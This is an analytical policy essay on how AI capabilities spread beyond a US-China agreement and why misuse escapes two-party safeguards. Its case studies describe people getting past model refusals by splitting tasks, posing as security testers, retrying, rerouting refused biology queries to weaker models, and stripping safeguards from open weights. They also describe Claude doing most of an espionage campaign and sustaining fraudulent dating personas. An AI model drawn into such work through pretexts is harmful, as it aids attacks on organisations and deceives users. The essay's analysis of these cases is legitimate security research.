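An agreement between the United States and China to hold back an AI capability loses much of its effect once other states and private users have that capability. In 2026 the best models that anyone could download performed about as well as the leading American models of three to eight months earlier, depending on the test. The newest and most capable systems spread more slowly, because few developers have enough chips to train them.

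### How a capability crosses a border

Diffusion, as researchers call this spread, happens fastest through ordinary paid access. A company in Kenya or Brazil can often open an account with an American developer and use its newest model the day it comes out. The model stays on the developer's computers, so the customer can use it without controlling it. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model.

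A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Once they are published, anybody with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it privately and train it further. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that publishing weights is irreversible, since users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody monitors.

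A developer in another country can also build a similar model itself, and this gets cheaper over time. Better algorithms reduce the computation that training needs, and better chips reduce the price of each computation. Developers learn new methods from published papers, from staff who change employers, and by inferring how a rival's product works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives two examples in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, several companies released their own within months.

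Distillation is a shortcut to the same end. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. This takes little text by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

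A distilled model is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where R1 scored 97%, but 62% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34% on the science questions. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computation needed to match a broad range of abilities by several times, and by more if the developer cares about only a few. A company can make distillation harder by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers.

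Theft avoids the cost of training. A thief has to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, then copy the weights. Even a large model's weights can fit on a portable drive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At four bits per parameter, a common degree of compression, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. Leaks have the same effect. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers.

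A developer that has no chips can rent them in a data centre abroad, upload its training data and download the finished weights without moving hardware across a border. Epoch AI lists renting and smuggling among the ways Chinese companies could get more computing power despite American export controls.

Developers can combine these routes. A company in a third state might download an open-weight model, then use rented chips to train it further on answers bought from a stronger model. An agreement that closed off only one route would probably leave the company with others.

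### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind had not been significantly better. The estimate is the average gap between that date and the day in question.

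"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch repeatedly resampled its test results to see how uncertain the scores were, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers have tuned them to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch cannot score them.

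*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026, using a different combined index. On that date the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any figure depends on the date of measurement. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

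Open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking, one of the capabilities that matter most for security. AISI gave its models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it had shortened.

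AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled there because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them. It also could not tell how soon an open-weight model would match two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

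That July, Kimi K3 gave a first indication. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The British and American institutes also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. An open-weight model can therefore be a few months behind in general and still fail entirely at the hardest tasks.

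The Decoder, a news site on AI, suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible, because a developer cannot copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give. By October the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Estimates of how far a country lags can depend as much on the test as on the model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American centre's overall estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI put the same model only five months behind on its short hacking tasks. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for a dangerous capability would do better to test for that capability than to rely on a general index.

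All these lags also depend on whether companies are willing to publish their models' weights. Meta advocated open weights in 2024 but later moved towards closed models, while the Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. Because most of the leading open-weight models come from American and Chinese companies, the two governments could lengthen the lags by forbidding companies to publish weights. Developers elsewhere would then have to train comparable models themselves.

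### What it costs to rebuild an older capability

Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Epoch AI's figures for individual models help explain why the range is so wide. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released 21 months later, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The computation used fell more than sixfold, or almost threefold a year. Because V3 also scored higher than GPT-4, the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell by more than that.

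Comparing a different pair of models gives a very different estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scored about the same but had taken about 4.0 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth as much. Algorithms did not improve that much in three months. Anthropic may have used more computation than it needed for that score, and DeepSeek may have learned from stronger models. Estimates of progress based on how little computation followers need to catch up can therefore be much higher than estimates of how fast the leaders' own methods improve. The computation followers need is more relevant to diffusion.

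Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about one and a half times Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ.

If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, after three years it is 27 times smaller, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, it is 216 times smaller, or about 4.6 × 10²³.

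To convert this into dollars, we can assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, achieves roughly that speed at 40% of its maximum.

| | At first | After three years, falling threefold a year | After three years, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
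| Hours of chip time | 69 million | 2.6 million | 320,000 |
| Rental cost | $139 million | $5.1 million | $640,000 |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 1,200 | 150 |

Hardware also improves. If the price of computing fell by a quarter each year as well, the $5.1 million would become about $2.2 million.

At first, a large technology company or the government of a large economy could afford to develop the capability, but it would also need 32,000 advanced chips in one place. Once the cost falls to $5.1 million, nearly all of the world's 190 or so governments and thousands of companies could afford it. At $640,000, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford it too.

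These costs cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed attempts. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. If the final run were a fifth of the budget, the project with the $5.1 million run would cost about $26 million in total. Most governments could still afford that, although many would struggle to hire the staff.

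Under the sixtyfold estimate, the same capability would take only 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years. That is about an eightieth of what Microsoft used to train Phi-3.5-mini, a 2024 model small enough to run on a phone. That rate may hold briefly as models catch up on particular tests, but it is hard to believe it could last three years across a broad range of abilities.

Using a model of a given quality has become cheaper too. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. One task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running the model on other hardware might cost more.

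### What runs on one machine

A model that fits on a single computer is the hardest kind to control, because its user needs neither a cloud account nor a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

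*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tracks the best open-weight model that would run on a top-of-the-range Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on one widely used index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptops' maximum memory did not change in that time, so nearly all of the gain came from the models.

Much of the difference came from two techniques. Compression stores each parameter in fewer bits but loses some accuracy. A "mixture of experts" design uses only part of the model for each token, which makes the model faster. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, and a programmer compressed it to 81 gigabytes. Better training also helped. An Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and scored 46, one point less.

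A model that scores 20 on the index is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 10, so the index does not support the article's description of the rise from 10 to 47 as more than two doublings of intelligence. The scores also come from uncompressed models, and the compressed versions that run on laptops do slightly worse. The article does not compare the laptop models with earlier closed models, so Epoch's 6 to 12 months is still the best estimate of the lag for models that run on a consumer machine.

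### Developers outside the United States and China

Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023, publishes the weights of many of its models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the autumn of 2026. The headline somewhat overstates Mistral's results, because the win over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the article highlights was Kimi's, on a test of financial research.

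Earlier figures give a better idea of how far behind Mistral's small models have been. In June 2025 the company released Magistral Small, which can run on one gaming graphics card. According to Epoch AI's data, it correctly answered 64% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 60% for the Claude model Anthropic had released eight months earlier. On a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 75%, compared with 77% for the Claude model.

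South Korea's LG AI Research did at least as well. Its EXAONE 4.0 model, released in July 2025, also fits on a gaming card and scored 74% on the science questions, one percentage point below OpenAI's o1, which came out seven months earlier. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon-40B model with about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the lowest requirement in the worked example.

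Public institutions can also train large models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than the 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example and more than Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Yet Apertus was clearly weaker than DeepSeek-V3 at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Its developers had other aims, including support for many languages and full openness about their training data, but the comparison suggests that a state with enough chips may still lack the methods that the best developers use.

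None of these developers leads the field, but a model can pose some risks without being the most advanced. If a certain level of skill in biology or hacking is dangerous, a model that reaches it is dangerous no matter who built it or how far ahead the leading models are by then. An agreement between the United States and China would leave France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates free to publish such a model.

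### Why the frontier spreads more slowly

The worked example holds the capability fixed while the cost of reaching it falls, but the leaders keep advancing. If their largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. At the same prices, such a run would cost about $8.9 billion and occupy about two million chips for 90 days. The cost of a frontier training run would then have risen 64-fold, while the cost of reproducing the fixed capability could have fallen by a factor of 27.

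A steady lag of six months is compatible with both trends. Other states would gain each capability half a year after the leaders but would never catch up. Agreements to prevent a race between the two leading states could therefore remain useful for years, whereas an agreement to stop all other states from acquiring a particular capability would mostly just delay them.

The lag may not stay constant. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, argued in August 2026 that it follows a cycle, growing when a leading developer finds a new method and shrinking as others work out what that developer did. A lag measured late in a cycle would underestimate how long the next advance might take to spread.

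Computing power gives the leaders their main advantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch doubts that copying and distillation can make up for a tenfold difference, partly because the leaders can also copy from their followers. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China will find it hard to expand its own chip production quickly. The gap could widen, since American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and will hold millions of chips, and the leaders may use their own models to speed up research. Epoch is less sure about the longer run, because China may learn to make better chips.

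A state that obtained the weights of a frontier model would still need hardware to use it widely. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of eleven 128-gigabyte laptops. Smaller models run on one laptop, but slowly if many agents share it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B produces about 50 tokens a second on such a machine. If the nearly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared that output, each would get one token every 14 seconds. Software that batches requests could improve on this, but not by enough to replace a data centre.

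Electricity is less of an obstacle. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared the same models on an Apple laptop chip and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, and found that the B200 delivered only about 1.4 times as much performance per watt. An individual can therefore run one capable model at a reasonable cost. But running thousands of copies at once for research, surveillance or cyberattacks still takes hardware that few organisations own.

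Control over the supply of that hardware is also concentrated, but mainly outside the United States and China. American companies design most of the advanced chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the fast memory that the chips need. A US-China agreement that limited AI by limiting chips would therefore depend partly on the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, even if nobody in those places could train a frontier model.

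## Why does misuse escape a two-party agreement?

A criminal who wants AI to help with an attack needs only one model that can do the job and will not refuse. Refusals from other models only delay the criminal. Misuse is therefore largely a weakest-link problem, and an agreement between two states does not cover every supplier. How much this matters depends on how capable the models outside the agreement are, and on whether the lack of a model was what held the criminal back.

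### Twelve suppliers and one user

In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, 12 suppliers have AI models that could help with some harmful task. Nine are in the United States and China, which have agreed on common safeguards, and three are in other countries. A covered supplier fails to stop a malicious user with probability 0.05, and an uncovered supplier with probability 0.6. The user tries all 12, and the results are independent.

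The user is unsuccessful only if all 12 suppliers hold firm, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.95⁹ × 0.4³ = 1 − 0.630 × 0.064 = 0.96.

Without any agreement, the user's chance of succeeding with at least one of the twelve suppliers would be 1 − 0.4¹², which is almost 1. The agreement makes nine of the suppliers far safer but reduces that chance by only about four percentage points. Even perfect safeguards at all nine would reduce it only to 0.94, because the user can usually succeed with one of the other three. The chance falls faster as the remaining suppliers join.

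| Suppliers covered | User's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | almost 1 |
| 9 (the two-state agreement) | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.77 |
| All 12 | 0.46 |

Covering the twelfth supplier makes more difference than covering the first eleven combined. But with all 12 covered, the user still has a 46% chance of succeeding, because someone who gets 12 tries will often find a mistake.

Safeguards may also fail more often than the assumed rate of 0.05. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian spyware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. Claude refused less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller pieces over several sessions. If each supplier's safeguards failed with probability 0.1, then even an agreement covering all 12 suppliers would leave the user a 72% chance of getting past at least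 one.

Real safeguards do not fail independently, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. In the extreme case, a user who can get past one covered supplier can get past every supplier, and a user who can get past one uncovered supplier can get past all the uncovered ones, so trying more suppliers of the same kind does not help. The user's chance of success is then 0.6 with or without the two-state agreement, and 0.05 with all 12 suppliers covered. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often the user succeeds, but dropping the assumption makes the two-state agreement look even weaker.

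A failure rate of 0.6 is too low for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Once a capable open-weight model exists, the user's chance of success is close to 1 whatever the other 11 suppliers do, and whether the model came from France or China. Common safeguards would therefore have to include a rule on publishing weights, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave out of the US-China talks.

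### When the outside models are weaker

The best defence of a two-state agreement is that the 12 models are not equally capable. If the three uncovered models cannot do the task at all, the user's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 0.37. Without the agreement, the user would almost certainly succeed through one of the nine suppliers in the two states. This is a large improvement, and it does not require a third state to sign.

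As an intermediate case, suppose an uncovered model that agrees to help is good enough for the task only one time in ten. Each of the three uncovered models then gives the user useful help with probability 0.06, and the overall chance that the user gets useful help is 0.48. If the uncovered models are good enough half the time, the overall chance is 0.78.

The two-state agreement therefore works best against a harmful use that only the newest models make possible. Its effect wears off as models from outside the two states improve enough to do the same task. If a two-year-old model can already do the task, the agreement has little effect from the beginning.

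### Where blocked users go

Anthropic's account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 shows that some users look for the least guarded model. In May 2026, one of the company's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected its ability to spread and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

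The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then sent sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models, with an automated check that failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

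Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, moved to weaker models instead because Anthropic's filters kept this work off its more capable ones. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards made the help less useful but did not stop the researcher.

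Anthropic does not claim that either group of scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. It could not see how much the competitor's model helped, and it has an interest in showing that its own safeguards work. Still, the chikungunya case is good evidence that switching suppliers takes little effort. Once somebody has built the software, its users may not know which model produced their answers.

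Some malicious users stay with a well-guarded supplier and disguise who they are. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI account. The activist's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. Other users buy access through unauthorised resellers, which create accounts under false identities. A shared rule on what models may answer would not prevent either kind of access, although the two governments could require suppliers to check customers' identities more carefully.

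### The Brookings-Tsinghua exchange

In a set of short essays, American and Chinese experts discussed whether the two countries could deal with misuse together. The experts belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university publication, dates the essays to 29 January 2026, four months before the two governments agreed to resume official talks.

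In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan starts from the fact that American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's best models. He first proposes common guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what the models may answer about hacking and chemical and biological weapons. These would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either country. In the 12-supplier example, the guidelines would bring the nine covered suppliers down to the low failure rate, but they would not stop the user from trying the other three.

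Chan also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including their possible identities and examples of their prompts. This could make repeated attempts much less rewarding, because the second supplier would already know about a user the first had caught. The two governments could also pass these warnings to suppliers in other countries without negotiating a wider agreement.

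His last proposal is for emergency channels between the two governments. If a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack look as if it came from the other, the governments could use these channels to establish what happened before they retaliated. Two parties are enough here because the danger is a misunderstanding between them. The channels would limit the consequences of misuse but wouldn't prevent it.

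Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these ideas but doubts that anyone could verify compliance. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear programmes easier to monitor, and states have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees some promise in screening people who seek to use advanced tools for making DNA, and in having wider society monitor the work of leading scientists. He thinks such measures will probably succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and he calls for a settlement between China and Taiwan. If he is right, even modest technical cooperation depends on solving one of the hardest disputes in world politics. That seems too pessimistic, because the 2015 promise on commercial hacking produced practical contacts while the dispute over Taiwan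 continued.

Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, believes cooperation is achievable on three conditions. It should deal with specific dangers, such as intrusion into hospital networks, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small steps. For instance, both countries could adopt similar limits on AI answers about chemical and biological topics before attempting anything larger. And it should not hold back legitimate development, especially in poorer countries.

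The last condition limits how far two states could close the gaps around their agreement. A ban on publishing weights would make it harder for malicious users to find an unguarded model, but it would also deprive companies and universities in developing countries of a cheap, adaptable tool. Qi opposes broad limits on diffusion and prefers to strengthen institutions and technical safeguards. He also points out that AI-assisted biological design is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. Neither Washington nor Beijing alone can fix those conditions in a third state.

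Zheng Lefeng, the most doubtful about a purely bilateral approach, calls US-China cooperation "necessary—but far from sufficient" because malicious users can exploit whichever system has the weakest rules. The nuclear non-proliferation system kept weapons away from non-state groups by controlling rare materials, making governments responsible for companies and laboratories on their territory, and building a consensus against nuclear terrorism. AI does not depend on a comparable material, and much of it is already in civilian hands. Zheng therefore wants the two countries to agree on red lines and then promote them through regional bodies and the United Nations.

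The calculation supports both parts of Zheng's claim, though the second needs a qualification. If the three suppliers in third states adopted strict safeguards and the nine American and Chinese ones did not, the user would succeed with probability 0.9998, so no wider agreement can work without the two leading states. Whether their cooperation falls far short of what is needed depends on the models from third states. Zheng describes AI as having a low threshold for entry, which is true of older capabilities but much less true of the newest.

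The official talks may not get even as far as Chan's proposals. Hass and Chan reported that, before the May 2026 summit, US Treasury officials named threats from non-state actors as a possible area of cooperation. Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines on biosecurity, AI-enabled hacking and use by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than one can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

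### Cyberattacks

The attackers in a well-documented case of AI-assisted espionage used an American company's safeguarded model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

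The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided each attack into technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, developing a way to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

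If Anthropic's attribution is correct, one of the two governments was behind this group, so an agreement against misuse by non-state actors would not have applied to it. The published report does not include the evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check it. The campaign also shows that a supplier's safeguards can fail. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and its own software mainly connected these to the model, so it could probably have switched to another sufficiently capable model without starting over.

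A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. But they got in because the owners had exposed the firewalls' login pages to the internet and protected them with weak passwords. When the attackers met up-to-date software or better defences, they usually failed and moved on to easier targets.

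In this case, AI let a few people attack on a scale that used to require a larger and more skilled team. Model access was not the bottleneck, because many models can write simple scripts, and stronger passwords would have kept the attackers out. A review of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 reached a related conclusion. High-risk users differed from low-risk ones more in how well they organised AI systems to work together than in their own technical skill.

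The best American models could fully exploit browser flaws that Kimi K3 could not, so access to one of those few models may be what an attacker lacks when trying to break into well-defended software. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in the period its September 2026 report covers. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, but the finding is consistent with tighter controls on a few models holding for a time.

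### Biological weapons

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type widely used to carry genes in medical treatments.

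Seventy-six randomly chosen participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that this comparison could not have detected a moderate effect. The group with language models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

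After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models seem to have helped them get further even when they did not finish.

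The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Participants also had to learn to work with their hands, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So access to a model was not the main bottleneck for novices in mid-2025. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials, which the trial supplied.

This result may not hold for later models or more skilled users. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. Judging by Hong's participants, little of this knowledge may reach beginners, but newer models could be better at guiding them. Anthropic says that its 2025 models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it cannot offer the same assurance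 about its current models.

Trained scientists with their own laboratories already have what the novices lacked, so a model can save them time. One customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filter allowed this because the research aimed to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes weaken a virus can also help someone preserve or enhance its effects. Filters cannot reliably tell the two purposes apart. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to users they have verified.

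Biology is nevertheless the strongest case for two states to adopt common safeguards. A single successful attack could do enormous harm, and weaker outside models may not help much with the hardest steps. Under those conditions, the calculation gave 0.37 rather than 0.96. The safeguards would have to be in place before the newest models could replace laboratory training.

### Fraud

Ordinary fraud needs much less capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a China-based app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which most of the people were not real. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 characters run by Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The apps charged users to send messages, and the studio advertised its service as fully human.

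The studio divided the work among models from several companies. Claude conducted the conversations, a smaller model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. The human workers, about one for every three AI characters, made the live video calls that convinced users the apps were genuine. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled, because each one looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the deception or the charges.

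Access to models barely limits this kind of fraud. A model does not need frontier skills to write affectionate messages, and a request for them may contain nothing that would make a guarded model refuse. In the 12-supplier example, the nine covered suppliers could fail to stop the user as often as the three uncovered ones, so the user would almost certainly succeed with or without an agreement. The studio's harder problems were getting its apps past Apple's and Google's reviewers, collecting payments and finding people for the video calls.

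China and the United States could still cooperate against the studio, which was in China and targeted users in the United States. Chinese police could act on evidence from American victims and payment companies. Such cooperation against a particular criminal business would work even if the business had used a model from a third state, but it couldn't reach a similar studio in a country that ignored American requests.

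### How much delay can two states buy?

Common safeguards in two states mainly delay harmful uses that depend on a capable model. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the covered models, and the uncovered ones reach it later. In the 12-supplier example, the user's chance is 0.37 during the delay and 0.96 afterwards. If the user tries all the suppliers once, at a random moment in the first two years, the overall chance is 0.81 with a six-month delay, 0.66 with a one-year delay and 0.52 with an 18-month delay. For a user willing to wait, the delay postpones the harm without making it less likely.

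AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. AISI estimates that the gap in hacking is four to seven months. If the two states agreed on common safeguards for the models their companies host but still let companies publish weights, they could expect to delay attackers by roughly that long.

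Forbidding publication could lengthen the time a developer in a third state would need to catch up. The record of French and South Korean developers suggests that it might add only a few months. It could add more, because those developers were able to learn from the weights and methods that Chinese companies published.

Distillation could shorten the delay. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the answers contain little about either. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since rivals use distillation to copy its products. But if the finding is right, a developer in a third state could release a dangerous model without meaning to build one.

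A delay of a few months helps more in some fields than in others. It does almost nothing to prevent fraud, because suitable models are already available. It can help a great deal against hacking if software companies use the time to fix flaws and their customers install the fixes, but it does little for a firewall with a weak password. AISI warns against applying its hacking estimate to other fields, so the likely delay in biology is unknown. If hands-on skill remains the main obstacle there, beginners may get little benefit from an unguarded model for some time after it appears. If newer models can teach that skill, the protection will last only until someone outside the agreement publishes one.

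## Which structural risks can two states reduce?

Structural risks can arise without a criminal or a faulty model, so safeguards against misuse do not prevent them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for treating them separately from misuse and accidents, because analysts who used only those two categories looked for a person or a machine at fault. Their counterexample was the railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, on one disputed account, helped to turn a crisis into a general war.

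A risk is structural, in the sense used here, if it would stay much the same even if any one person behaved better. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. More careful engineers would have faced the same pressure to impress a chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

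AI can also create such pressure between states, which could start a war even if no AI system is used in the fighting. If better sensors and data analysis let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might escalate early in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

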